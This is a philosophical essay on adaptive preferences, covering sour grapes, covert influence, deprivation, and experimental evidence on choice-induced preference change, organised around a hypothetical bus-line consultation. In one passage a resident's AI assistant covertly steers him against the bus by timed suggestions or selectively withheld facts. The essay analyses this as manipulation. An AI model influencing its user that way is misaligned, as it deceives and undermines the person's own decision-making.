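Elster proposed some formal marks of autonomy. A person who wants something out of reach more than anything within reach has presumably not adapted. He also tentatively suggested that an autonomous person's strict ranking of two options should not reverse when the range of available options changes. Mongin shows that these marks conflict in Elster's own example of the Industrial Revolution. People came to want a fairer industrial society than the one they had, which counts in favour of their autonomy, but their ranking of the old society and the new one reversed, which counts against it. Mongin also doubts that anyone's wants supply the figures Elster needs, since Elster's example has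 people who have never seen an industrial society evaluating one. The rule against reversals would also count against Ben, who used to rank the bus above cycling.

### Three ways to tell Ana from Ben

Ana and Ben both stopped wanting the bus line because it closed. Elster therefore needs a principled difference between them, and Colburn finds three candidates in Elster's work.

One difference, for Elster, is that adaptation is a "purely causal process", while people plan their characters through conscious strategy. But every preference has causes, including Ben's. Unless character planning frees people from the causal order, which Elster never argues, Ben's change was purely causal in any sense that Ana's was.

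Another candidate is consciousness, since Ben knew what he was doing and Ana did not. This is closer to what Elster cares about, but most preferences form without people noticing. People do not deliberately make themselves hungry before dinner or sleepy at bedtime, yet their preferences for eating and sleeping can still be autonomous.

The remaining candidate is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order preferences shape planned ones. Colburn takes this most seriously, because it would let Elster borrow the endorsement account and Dworkin's definition of autonomy as a second-order capacity. But it would sort some cases wrongly. Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife has a second-order preference for obedience, which might lead her to suppress her dislike of the dishes without noticing. She might have acquired that preference because her society offered so little to independent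 women. Her obedience would then be a second-order case of sour grapes, yet the proposal would by definition classify it as character planning. Colburn also imagines someone who is constantly hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more. The proposal would classify her new taste as adaptive because a strong first-order desire shaped it, even though she knows what she is doing.

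### Colburn's repair

Colburn thinks Elster was right to look to autonomy for the difference, but needed a better account of it. On Colburn's account, autonomy "consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable" and living by that decision. This is close to Joseph Raz's picture of the autonomous person as part author of his life. Two conditions determine whether someone decides for herself.

The endorsement condition is that a person would judge some of the possibilities for her life to be valuable if she reflected on what to pursue. As on Dworkin's account, she need not actually reflect. Colburn describes a woman with a talent for both genetics and the piano who spends her life looking for a cure for cancer. She may never have weighed the two careers against each other, but she knew her alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked.

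The independence condition is that her reflection is, or would be, free from factors that limit how far she can be said to be deciding for herself. This is nearly the same as Dworkin's procedural independence, and just as vague. Colburn makes it more precise with the idea of covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference but would stop explaining it if she knew that it did, so her merely being unaware of it is not enough.

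Colburn borrows his main example from Roger Crisp's work on advertising. A cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice-cream during a film, and at the interval people in the audience want ice-cream. They explain this by saying how nice it would be, but somebody who knew about the adverts would cite those instead. Normally the two kinds of explanation overlap. If Colburn says that he plays the harp because he took it up years ago and wants to see it through, other people will explain his playing in much the same way. But when a cult has brainwashed a new member, other people's explanations of why she joined leave out her own account of seeing the light, so it is difficult to say that the decision was hers.

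Less spectacular advertising can work in the same way. Crisp imagines a cosmetic, Pongo Peach, whose adverts link it to an unconscious desire for adventure. The link works only if the buyer doesn't notice it, because an advert that openly advised people with a sense of adventure to buy this make-up would be absurd.

This gives Colburn what Elster lacked. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, while everyone else says he thinks they are sour because he can't reach them. He could not accept their explanation and still think the grapes sour for that reason, so the influence on him is covert. Ben says that the bus had gone and he decided to make the best of it, and his neighbours would give the same explanation. Colburn concludes that adaptive preference formation is always covert and character planning never is, although a planner may use covert methods. Someone who fails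 to change his own tastes could hire an expert in hidden persuasion to change them, and his decision to do so would still be in the open.

The repair also shows what Elster was trying to capture with each of his attempts. Consciousness, for example, mattered because covert influences must be unconscious, though most unconscious processes are not covert.

### Whether the hidden explanation has to be hidden

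Colburn's condition may be too narrow to catch all manipulation. Crisp notes that people can learn that a cinema has been using subliminal adverts and still want the ice-cream. Colburn replies that the explanation of their desire must then have changed. Either they have found independent reasons for wanting ice-cream, or they disown the desire and experience it as a craving. But a viewer might read the cinema's apology and explain her desire by saying that it is a warm evening, although she has sat through plenty of warm evenings in cinemas without wanting ice-cream. If this counts as the new explanation, a manipulator can make his influence acceptable by confessing once it has taken hold. If the adverts are still the real explanation, they explain her desire even though she knows about them, so they are not covert by Colburn's definition.

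The condition also seems to cover some ordinary mistakes. One example is the resident who votes no because she misread the plan and thinks that the bus would pass her bedroom window until dawn. Her misreading explains her vote only as long as she is unaware of it. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes the misreading a covert influence and implies that she did not decide for herself. That is a strange conclusion, since she only needs to look at the map again. Colburn could answer that her belief about the bus explains her vote, and that she would cite this belief herself. But the fox would also cite his belief that the grapes are sour, and disqualifying him requires asking where that belief came from. The relevant difference is probably that the fox has a motive for his mistake and the resident does not, but the covertness condition does not capture this difference.

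Neither problem is fatal, partly because Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient. Other defects could therefore still undermine independence. In a footnote, he mentions one that worries David Zimmerman, who thinks Elster can't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation. A prisoner who deliberately rids herself of every desire that her cell frustrates has planned her character as openly as Ben did, and she may endorse the result, but few people would consider her a good example of someone running her own life.

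### Coherence, approval and Dorsey's red herring

Other philosophers have looked for the fox's defect in how his preferences fit together. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes do not. The fox changes his mind about one bunch of grapes without rethinking what he likes in grapes. Ben also revised his reasons, and now cares more about exercise and less about arriving dry. One advantage of this approach is that the council could look for incoherence without knowing anyone's history. If Ana dismisses the bus because it was unreliable but happily uses an equally unreliable train at weekends, something is odd about her reasons.

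Zimmerman objects that Bovens is wrong to focus on the content of the preferences, because doing so leads him to overlook some kinds of sour grapes. A more thorough fox might persuade himself that all grapes of that colour are sour. His preferences would then fit together, but he would have deceived himself about more grapes. Incoherence may be good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a person can remove it by adapting more completely.

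Donald Bruckner defends many of the preferences that Elster's account makes suspect. He thinks that a preference someone has adjusted to her options can be fully rational and worth pursuing, and he starts from a presumption in its favour. He distinguishes worthy preferences from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal on reflection. He concedes that the idea of reflective approval needs more work, because people can reflect and still approve of irrational things, while requiring full information would be excessive. He resists the view, held by some of his opponents, that a person who sets her aspirations very low to avoid frustration wastes her life whether or not she approves.

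Bruckner is convincing about what Ana has reason to do. She likes her evenings at home and approves of liking them, so it would be silly to spend them wishing for a bus. But Elster was asking what other people may conclude from her preference, and in particular whether the council may cite it to justify closing the line. The council can be wrong to do so even if Ana is right to stay in.

Dale Dorsey takes the most sceptical position in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. One reason to think so is that Ana's preference could have come about in some other way, say through a taste for television unrelated to the closure. If her preference is bad for her, it would be just as bad with that origin, and if it isn't, it is hard to see what adaptation adds.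 Tore Sandven had earlier criticised Elster from a similar direction in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), denying any basic conflict between being autonomous and adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve.

Colburn can accept a good deal of this. On his account, the problem is covert influence, which can come from hypnosis and hidden adverts as well as from adaptation. Sour grapes in Elster's narrow sense are always covert, so the category still helps to find suspect preferences even if it does not explain what is wrong with them. Some of the disagreement is also about words. Many philosophers call any preference that people shape to their options "adaptive". In that sense Ben's preference is adaptive, and Dorsey is surely right that adaptation alone is unobjectionable.

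*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies more directly, arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a specific error of reasoning. An option's unavailability can be a good reason to stop pursuing it, but not to think that its qualities have changed or matter less. Someone with a long commute may rank fuel efficiency above a handsome interior when choosing a car. If the efficient car sells out, she may sensibly buy the handsome one, but she still has the long commute, so she has no new reason to care less about fuel. If she now says that fuel efficiency was never important, she is making a mistake. This is why the fox should have said only "I can't reach them." Because adaptation specifically produces this error, Dorsey's opponents can cite it in reply. The argument would not apply to someone who has simply lost the taste for grapes and gives no reasons.

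### Ana, Ben and Dev again

Ana passed the endorsement test easily. Elster and Colburn give the council reason to be suspicious, but they do not settle her case, because nobody knows why she changed. Suppose a friend suggests that she lost interest in the bus simply because it closed. If she laughs and says that this is probably true, and that she is happier not fretting about it, she can know the explanation and keep her preference, so the preference is not covert. If she insists that the buses were dreadful, the council could compare this with what she said when they were running. If she goes quiet and admits that she would quite like to see her sister on Thursdays, the friend has helped her more than any rule for discounting answers would have. But this conversation requires somebody who has already guessed the right explanation, which a council working from a pile of forms has not done.

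Ben's preference is authentic on every account. He planned the change, he can explain it, his reasons are coherent, and he approves of the result. There would be reason for doubt only if his wish to be a cyclist were itself a covert response to losing the bus, and nothing suggests that. Yet his answer justifies the original decision no better than Ana's does, since he would still prefer the bus if the town had not closed it. Because his preference is his own, the council should take it as a reliable sign that restoring the line now would do little for him. Whether closing the line was fair to him is a separate question, and Elster's circle threatens the council's answer to it even though Ben's autonomy is intact.

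Dev stopped wanting the bus because his assistant steered him, not because he couldn't have it, so Elster would class his case as manipulation rather than sour grapes. Colburn's account does cover Dev, and it distinguishes his assistant from Cara's chatbot, which Dworkin's did not. Cara can explain her vote by saying that the line would cost too much and that she learned this from a chatbot, and anyone else would explain it the same way. If Dev's assistant worked by, say, mentioning taxis whenever he was tired and in a hurry, he would not accept that as his reason for voting no, and the influence would be covert. But if it gave him true facts in favour of taxis and withheld the rest, he might learn about the selection and reply that the facts are still true. He would then be in the position of the viewer who still wants her ice-cream after the cinema has apologised. But if Dev had told the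 assistant to wean him off the bus by any means, his change of mind would count as character planning.

Eva would also pass Colburn's test. She can say openly that she doesn't want the bus because buses were never for people like her, and a neighbour who knew her family would say the same.

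## Preferences formed under deprivation

Eva's answer has passed nearly every test so far. Elster's idea does not apply to her either, because the fox once wanted the grapes, whereas Eva never wanted the bus. If something is wrong with her "no", the problem arose before she had any view about buses.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people in a similar position but usually in much harsher circumstances. Both kept Elster's idea that people adjust their wants to what they can have, but dropped the requirement that a person once wanted something else. The broader sense of "adaptive preference" grew out of their work.

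### Sen's widows

Like Elster, Sen argued against measuring how well people are doing by how satisfied they are. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his 1985 remark that someone who is underfed, unsheltered and ill can still rank high on happiness if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". In his Tanner Lectures at Cambridge that year, published as *The Standard of Living* (1987), he observed that a person could be happy without having much freedom.

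One of Amartya Sen's examples, which Nussbaum retells in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, when Bengal had just been through a famine. Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned many widows and widowers, among others. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. If a health service had divided its budget between equally large groups of widows and widowers according to how many in each group complained, the widowers would have received about 95 per cent of the money.

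The survey asked people to judge their health but did not ask what they wanted. A widow who called her health good might still have welcomed a doctor's visit. So the figures are better evidence that people's standards adapt than that their preferences do. Adapted standards are enough for Sen's argument against using satisfaction as a measure, since people judge their satisfaction by the same standards.

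Nussbaum points out that Sen's cases are broader than Elster's in that they include lifelong habits, and narrower in that they all concern basic goods such as food and health. She thinks the narrower focus is an improvement. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave that up when she saw that she couldn't. Plenty of short people stop wanting to be basketball stars. By Elster's criteria these changes look like sour grapes, but most people are better off for making them. The feudal peasant who stopped hoping for political equality is a more worrying case, and Nussbaum thinks this is because people have a right to political equality but not to a career in basketball. Elster cannot give this explanation because he offers no theory of what people have a right to.

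### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Vasanti, a poor working woman in India, stayed for years with a husband who physically abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that a wife had to put up with it once she had left her own family and depended on her husband. It did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. Eventually she left him. According to Nussbaum (2012), she took out a loan through SEWA, an organisation for self-employed women, paid back the money her brothers had lent her, and later repaid almost all of the SEWA loan. She also began helping other battered women report their cases, and pressed the police to act on them.

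Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, which paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest or think anyone was wronging her. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. They had also not thought it bad that they lacked electricity, teachers and buses. After a government programme encouraged them to question these conditions, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities.

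These women may not have *preferred* what they had. A defender of the preference view can say that Vasanti stayed because leaving looked worse, and that the village women put up with dirty water because they didn't know what else was possible. When they had better options and more information, they chose differently. If so, nothing was wrong with their preferences, and a policy of satisfying informed preferences would have served them well. Nussbaum partly concedes this about Vasanti, whose adaptation she considers the shallowest of the three, and wonders whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse.

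Jayamma is a harder case for the objector. She knew what the kiln paid men but lacked the idea that she was entitled to the same, and more facts about wages would not necessarily have given her that idea. The objection still has some force, because she also believed that the wages could not be changed, and that belief may explain her silence just as well as contentment does.

### Why satisfaction cannot measure justice

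Shifting standards make a satisfaction score unreliable, but Sen and Nussbaum also argue that it would be the wrong measure even if it were accurate. Sen's example is a person who cannot get the nourishment she needs. He thinks this matters in itself, whether or not she is unhappy about it. If a ruler found a reliable way to make people content with very little, they would report their satisfaction accurately, but it would still make sense to ask whether he was treating them justly.

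A utilitarian has a partial answer, because malnutrition causes pain and early death, which lower people's welfare whether or not they complain about being hungry. But that answer does not cover Jayamma's unequal pay if she really doesn't mind it. Asking her how she feels about the pay cannot settle whether it is unjust.

Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, which Nussbaum describes in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* as "what people are actually able to do and to be". Sen has declined to say which capabilities are central, but Nussbaum gives a list that includes health, bodily integrity, education, political liberties and the ability to hold property on equal terms with men. She wants governments to guarantee these capabilities and leave people free not to use them. A woman who can vote but stays at home has the capability, while a woman whom the law bars from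 voting does not, even if neither wants to vote.

When people choose the basic principles of a society, Nussbaum would disregard a habitual preference against having something on her list of central capabilities, but she would count an equally habitual preference for having it. Since habit would disqualify both, she must be judging preferences by their content. This raises worries about paternalism, and she has to show that the list is more than her own opinion.

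Part of Nussbaum's evidence is that these preferences change in only one direction. Women who learn to read do not wish to become illiterate again, and the women of Andhra Pradesh would not go back to living as they did before the programme. She thinks this makes their new preferences look learned rather than adapted again. This supports her view, but doesn't settle the matter alone, because habits and addictions can be hard to reverse too. A critic could also say that the programme's organisers had simply taught the women a new standard. Nussbaum's case is helped by the fact that many of these women have lived both ways, and so speak of their earlier lives with some authority.

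Nussbaum also considers women who return to the veil after years without it. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted having given up veiling but vehemently opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. Nussbaum does not count her as a counterexample, because Khala never objected to women having the capability to choose. That seems right, but Nussbaum's standard for a counterexample is hard to meet. She asks for women who have experienced all the central capabilities and who, with full information and without intimidation, would deny them to every woman, and very few people are likely to fit that description.

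### Deformed, not her own, or bad for her

Sen and Nussbaum focused mainly on what should replace satisfaction as a measure and said less about what is wrong with an adaptive preference. Ann Cudd offers one answer. She calls such preferences deformed desires and describes a process in which "the oppressed come to desire that which is oppressive to them" and turn away from goods they would want if they were not oppressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Paul Benson's example of a college student who does well and has many friends but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Her case has little to do with poverty, since she wants a look that an industry has taught women to want.

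Anita Superson and others who study deformed desires tend to add that such desires are not autonomous, or at least that people acquire them only when something has already damaged their autonomy. This would explain why the student's desire seems to have less authority than her friend's desire to learn the piano, without anyone having to say that beauty treatments are bad. But if we conclude that Vasanti's wish to stay in her marriage was not her own, we lose the usual reason for letting her decide. Marilyn Friedman, whose example of the obedient wife was a problem for Frankfurt, thinks that a woman who stays with an abusive partner can be autonomous if she has considered the alternatives and rejected them.

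The philosopher Serene Khader therefore separates the question of whether a preference is adaptive from the question of whether the person is autonomous. In her 2011 book, which Robeyns summarises, a person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in good ones. A woman can be autonomous and know her own mind, yet still want something that is bad for her because her circumstances were bad. Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague and basic, because people from different cultures are more likely to agree about the need for food than about the ideal life.

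The last condition is the weak point because it depends on a judgement about what a person would have wanted if she had grown up somewhere else, and the "we" who make that judgement will usually be outsiders. Khader recognises this and lists three mistakes they are likely to make. They may treat an external obstacle as a fact about the person's psychology, overlook that she is giving up one good to get another, or fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing.

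Rosa Terlazzo thinks the notion of an adaptive preference is important for criticising injustice, but she wants a version that respects the people it describes. She tries to keep the idea of lost autonomy by placing the requirement for autonomy on a person's options, not on the option she prefers. Suppose two women both prefer to devote themselves to their husbands. One could have had a job, an income and a home of her own, and the other had no alternative. On Terlazzo's account, the woman with no alternative may lack sufficient autonomy, but a life of devotion is still something a person could choose autonomously. This is more respectful than saying that the woman's values are defective. She might still be offended to hear that her preference is less autonomous than her neighbour's when they have the same reasons for it and hold it just as firmly.

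Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, adds that the same preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Before an experience that transforms what she cares about, a person might be better off going through a different one. Afterwards, the things she has learned to want may be better for her than the things she never learned to want. For example, a man who left school at fourteen to work on a fishing boat may be right that he would hate an office job now, but staying at school may still have been better for him.

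### Dupes, and people who cannot be believed

Uma Narayan uses the example of secluded Sufi Pirzadi women to argue against treating oppressed women as dupes. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, explains that the women in Narayan's case live partly on the income from a shrine. The shrine's appeal to visitors depends on the women's visible purity, so veiling is part of how they earn a living. Deniz Kandiyoti calls this sort of arrangement "bargaining with patriarchy". An outsider who closed the shrine to liberate the women would take away that income without changing the rest of their situation.

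The women's veiling is good evidence of what they prefer given their options, but hardly any evidence of whether they like having only those options. Likewise, a worker does not endorse a low wage by accepting it. Many supposed examples of adaptive preference may come from confusing a choice among limited options with approval of the limits, and Narayan's example shows how easy it is to do so from a distance. Bargaining does not rule out adaptation, though, since a woman may begin by bargaining and come to believe in the terms.

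Elizabeth Barnes, who writes about disability, raises a different objection. Many disabled people say that they are content with their lives, and surveys also suggest this, but other people often reply that they must have adapted. Barnes argues that this reply assumes what is in dispute, that being disabled is bad in the way that being hungry is bad. It also prevents disabled people's testimony from counting against that assumption. If a deaf woman says that deafness has made her life worse, people take this as evidence that deafness is bad, but if she says that it hasn't, they take it as evidence that she has adapted. A hostile majority could dismiss the contentment of gay people in the same way.

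Barnes's objection is powerful but does not apply equally everywhere. A doctor can establish that the women of Andhra Pradesh were malnourished without asking how they felt, so showing that something is wrong does not require assuming that their contentment is a mistake. Deafness has no comparable independent test, because people disagree about whether it makes a life worse, and those who have lived with it know most about that. The label "adaptive" is therefore safest when there is independent evidence of harm, and most dangerous when the contentment itself is the only ground for suspicion. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* takes a related view of patients, proposing that the task is to understand how a preference came to make sense to the person who has it, rather than to evaluate it in isolation.

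Nussbaum replies to the charge of disrespect that the idea of adaptive preferences has served oppressed people well. In a British prison, Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote that Indians had come to accept British rule as natural and had developed "the mentality of a good country-house servant". For him, noticing this was the start of a search for independence. The example is good, but Nehru was describing a group he belonged to. A person who says that she used to accept too little is criticising her own past and usually has evidence for it, but she can reasonably ask an official who says the same about her how he knows.

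### Khader against social conditions for autonomy

Khader (2020) extends the worry about disrespect to theories that treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself, including Marina Oshana's. Terlazzo's account seems open to the same objection, since it also makes a person's autonomy depend on her options. Khader does not deny that oppressed people have too few options, but she asks what happens if we describe this as a lack of autonomy.

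Making good conditions part of autonomy can support paternalism. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, then oppressed people are by definition less entitled to do so than the people who dominate them, even if they reason better than anyone around them. And if opportunities and self-government are parts of one good, a gain in opportunities can make up for a loss of self-government, even if nobody wanted the opportunities. Someone who took away something a woman cared about could then claim to have increased her autonomy.

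Khader illustrates this with Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and takes care never to seem aggressive, because otherwise her clients and colleagues would think less of her. Complying helps Lydia but also helps sustain the expectation, while refusing would harm her but help weaken it. If she came to enjoy these habits and her firm forbade them in the name of equality, women might benefit in the long run, but Lydia would lose something she values. Khader wants a concept of autonomy that lets us notice this loss.

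Oshana has replied that bad conditions, not the theories that describe them, reduce people's autonomy. Natalie Stoljar says the theory calls only for giving women more options, so it does not license coercion. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to provide an option. No woman can easily opt out of a beauty standard that everyone else follows, and Clare Chambers has argued for a ban on breast implants for this sort of reason. Oshana seems right that a claim about autonomy can be true even if officials misuse it. But philosophers' intuitions about these cases conflict, and Khader can say that it is then reasonable to prefer the less harmful concept. She also has a simpler argument, that we can already say someone unjustly lacks opportunities without adding that she lacks autonomy.

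### Override, deliberate or widen the options

These disagreements lead to different advice for anyone who meets a preference like Jayamma's.

Overriding such a preference is easiest to defend when the preference helps maintain a norm that also harms other people, as in Chambers's argument for a ban, or when the override takes the form of a constitutional guarantee. Nussbaum overrides preferences only through such guarantees. A woman's belief that women shouldn't vote does not count against giving women the right to vote, but she doesn't have to use it. Oshana goes further and thinks that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a person's autonomy. Khader objects partly on the practical ground that people who resist a reform often know something about its effects that the reformers don't. Reformers lose that information if they decide in advance that the resistance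 is a symptom of deprivation.

In her 2011 book, Khader advises deliberating with the people concerned. A development worker who suspects that people have adaptive preferences first talks with them to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion seems justified, they look together for a way to change things. Robeyns cites Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township as an example of this approach. Such conversations can also change the mind of the person who starts them. Nussbaum used to think that property rights mattered only as a means to other things and gave them little prominence on her list of central capabilities. She revised the list after women in India told her how important it was to them to own land in their own names.

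Widening people's options and then asking them again avoids having to judge their original preference. SEWA's loan gave Vasanti the means to live differently, whatever she had thought about a wife's lot. This approach works best when the new option leaves the old ones in place. The Pirzadi women would presumably welcome another source of income, but closing the shrine to push them towards one would take away the source they already have.

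The council might begin by applying Khader's three conditions to Eva. Her "no" meets the first only if doing without an evening bus conflicts with her basic flourishing. If she spends her evenings with her family and can walk to the shops, it probably doesn't, and in that case her preference is not adaptive in Khader's sense, however unequal the town was when she was growing up. If she has turned down night work or missed hospital appointments because she can't get home, the case for calling her preference adaptive is much stronger.

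The council should also find out what she means when she says that buses were never for people like her. Perhaps the drivers did not stop on her street, or the other passengers stared. In that case she is reporting how the service treated people, not a lack of ambition, and she may sensibly expect the restored line to treat her the same way. She may also prefer that the town spend the money on something her street would actually use, rather than on the buses.

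Statistics might help the council a little. Tania Burchardt, using a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970, found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. If the answers from Eva's street differed from those of similar people elsewhere in town, the council would have some reason to think that upbringing had affected them. But a pattern across a street does not show which residents would have answered differently with a different upbringing. And if the council looks for such patterns only among those who said no, it is treating Eva as Barnes says people treat the disabled, since it would have accepted a "yes" from her without checking.

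The council would do better to ask her what a bus for people like her would be like, put a stop on her street at a fare she can afford, and run the line for six months. If she then says yes, the council has learned something about her first answer. If she says no, it should accept that, and it should commit to doing so before the trial begins, because asking people repeatedly until they agree is not really consulting them. In the meantime her vote counts as much as anyone's, since an equal say does not depend on having had a fair start.

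If Terlazzo is right about timing, Eva may be correct that the bus would now do little for her, even if she would have been better off growing up using it. Her eight-year-old niece, who lives on the same street, is still forming her idea of who buses are for, and whether the bus stops on their street will affect that idea.

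## Evidence that preferences adapt

Elster's claim that people's wants drift towards what they can have is an empirical one. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea since the 1950s, usually with small household goods, and survey researchers have looked for signs of it in people's reports about their health and income.

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings, which can change for several reasons. The person may want the thing less. She may want it as much as ever but have a new idea of what counts as a 6 out of 10. Or her ratings may vary even when neither her preference nor her use of the scale has changed. Experimenters have had most trouble with this last problem, and survey researchers with changes in how people use the scale.

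### Choosing a toaster

This research began with an experiment by Jack Brehm, reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm wanted to test the new theory of cognitive dissonance, which Elster later used to explain the fox's sour grapes. According to the theory, someone who chooses a toaster over a radio is uncomfortable about the radio's good features, and can feel better by deciding that the radio was not so good after all.

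Brehm asked 225 women students at the University of Minnesota to rate eight new articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, each student could have one of two articles, which he pretended to have picked at random. For some students he offered two articles that they had rated between half a point and a point and a half apart, and for others the gap was two or three points. He boxed the chosen article, tied it with string and put it with the student's belongings. She then rated all eight again with the articles out of sight. (Nobody actually got to keep anything, and Brehm reports that only two or three of the students showed resentment.)

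When students chose between two articles they had rated closely, their rating of the chosen one rose by 0.26 of a point and their rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after a correction for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle. The gap between the two articles widened by 0.92, which was not significantly different from the 0.62 for students whose two articles were further apart. Among students who also read a short report on the good and bad points of the articles, the gap widened by 0.79 for closely rated articles and by 0.11 for those further apart, a significant difference. Another 30 students received an article as a gift instead of choosing one, and on average their corrected rating of it did not change. Brehm concluded that the chosen article's rating rose because the student had chosen it, not because she owned it.

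He left out 48 students who had chosen the article they had rated lower, and he checked that this could not explain his main results. For the next fifty years, most psychologists who used the method, known as the free-choice paradigm, treated such exclusions as harmless.

### Ratings that spread when nothing has changed

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method would produce Brehm's result even if choosing had no effect on anyone. Suppose a hundred people each rate a red mug and a blue mug at 6. Their ratings are imprecise, and fifty of them actually like the red mug at 7 and the blue one at 5, while the other fifty like them the other way round. These preferences never change. Each person then picks the mug she likes better. When they rate the mugs again, their errors average out, so the chosen mugs score 7 and the rejected mugs score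 5. The chosen mug seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point. If the experimenter had averaged the ratings by colour instead of by choice, each mug would have scored 6 both times.

Excluding people who choose against their first rating introduces the same bias, because everyone who remains made a choice that matched their rating, while a control group that never chose still includes those who would have chosen against theirs. Chen and Risen prove more generally that the ratings of chosen and rejected items will on average move apart even if every preference is perfectly stable. Their proof assumes only that preferences partly guide both ratings and choices, and that ratings are imperfect.

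The same problem can affect studies that measure choices alone. Egan, Santos and Bloom let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers assumed that the figure would be 50 if the first choice had changed nothing. Chen and Risen explain why this was a mistake. Someone who picks an apple over a banana has probably ruled out three of the six possible rankings of apple, banana and cherry. Only one of the remaining three puts the banana above the cherry, so stable preferences would produce a figure closer to 33 per cent.

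Chen and Risen then ran the experiment with a better control. Eighty students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. Half of them chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's method, and their chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their prints had already moved 1.75 places further apart. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew for certain that they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places further apart for students who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

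So about four-fifths of the shift in the first experiment, and half in the second, occurred without any choice. This makes adaptation hard to detect in one person. If Ana had rated the bus before the closure and again a year later, and her rating had dropped by a point, the council could not have told from the two ratings whether she had lost interest or had only answered a little differently.

### What survives the correction

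Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment ten thousand times with participants whose true preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart, and they spread much further when the initial ratings were similar. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, which Brehm had taken as support for it.

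The criticism also affects an experiment that seemed to confirm Elster's idea that the fox's preferences change without its awareness. People with amnesia showed the usual spreading although they could not remember what they had chosen. But Chen and Risen's students also showed spreading when they chose only after the second ranking, so the amnesia result may not show that choosing changed anyone's preferences.

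Researchers have since found ways round the problem, such as making the choice blind. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters, so their choices could not reflect their tastes. They still came to like the destinations they thought they had picked, but not those a computer had picked for them.

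Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with adequate controls and found an effect of d = 0.26, against 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis that had not made the correction. (The statistic d expresses a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.) *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a much larger meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), covers 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explains it. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that about two-thirds of the people who choose show more spreading than the average person in the control condition. The experiment in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, which asked participants to compare the items directly, found no sign of the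 effect, but the weight of the evidence now favours a real effect of modest size.

Even a modest effect is a problem for economists who infer preferences from past choices to predict future ones. *Does choice change preferences* points out that this is warranted only if people's patterns of choice are stable. It is less clear how much we can learn about the fox from this effect. How long it lasts is uncertain, since the only study with a three-year follow-up that Izuma and Murayama discuss did not report a significant difference from its control group by then. More seriously, the effect seems to depend on having chosen. Students did not come to like an item more after Brehm gave it to them, and people did not come to like a holiday more after a computer picked it for them. The fox did not choose its height and Ana did not choose to close the bus line, so the effect may not explain their preferences.

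### Essays against one's own opinion

Other tests of dissonance also bear on Elster's account, although they don't involve options that people can't have. In the best-known design, called induced compliance, people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. The experimenter makes some of them feel free to refuse and tells the others to write it. In a 1967 study that Chen and Risen cite, people who had freely agreed came to accept the essay's position more than people who had no choice. Almost everyone agrees to write the essay, so agreeing reveals nothing about them, and the problem with the mugs does not arise.

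In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of this design in 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants. They found no significant difference in attitude between people who had felt free to refuse and people who had not, although the theory predicts more change in the first group. People who had written an essay against their own view did end up closer to the opposing view than people who had written a neutral essay. Their own arguments may have persuaded them, which would make them more like Cara with her cost figures than like the fox.

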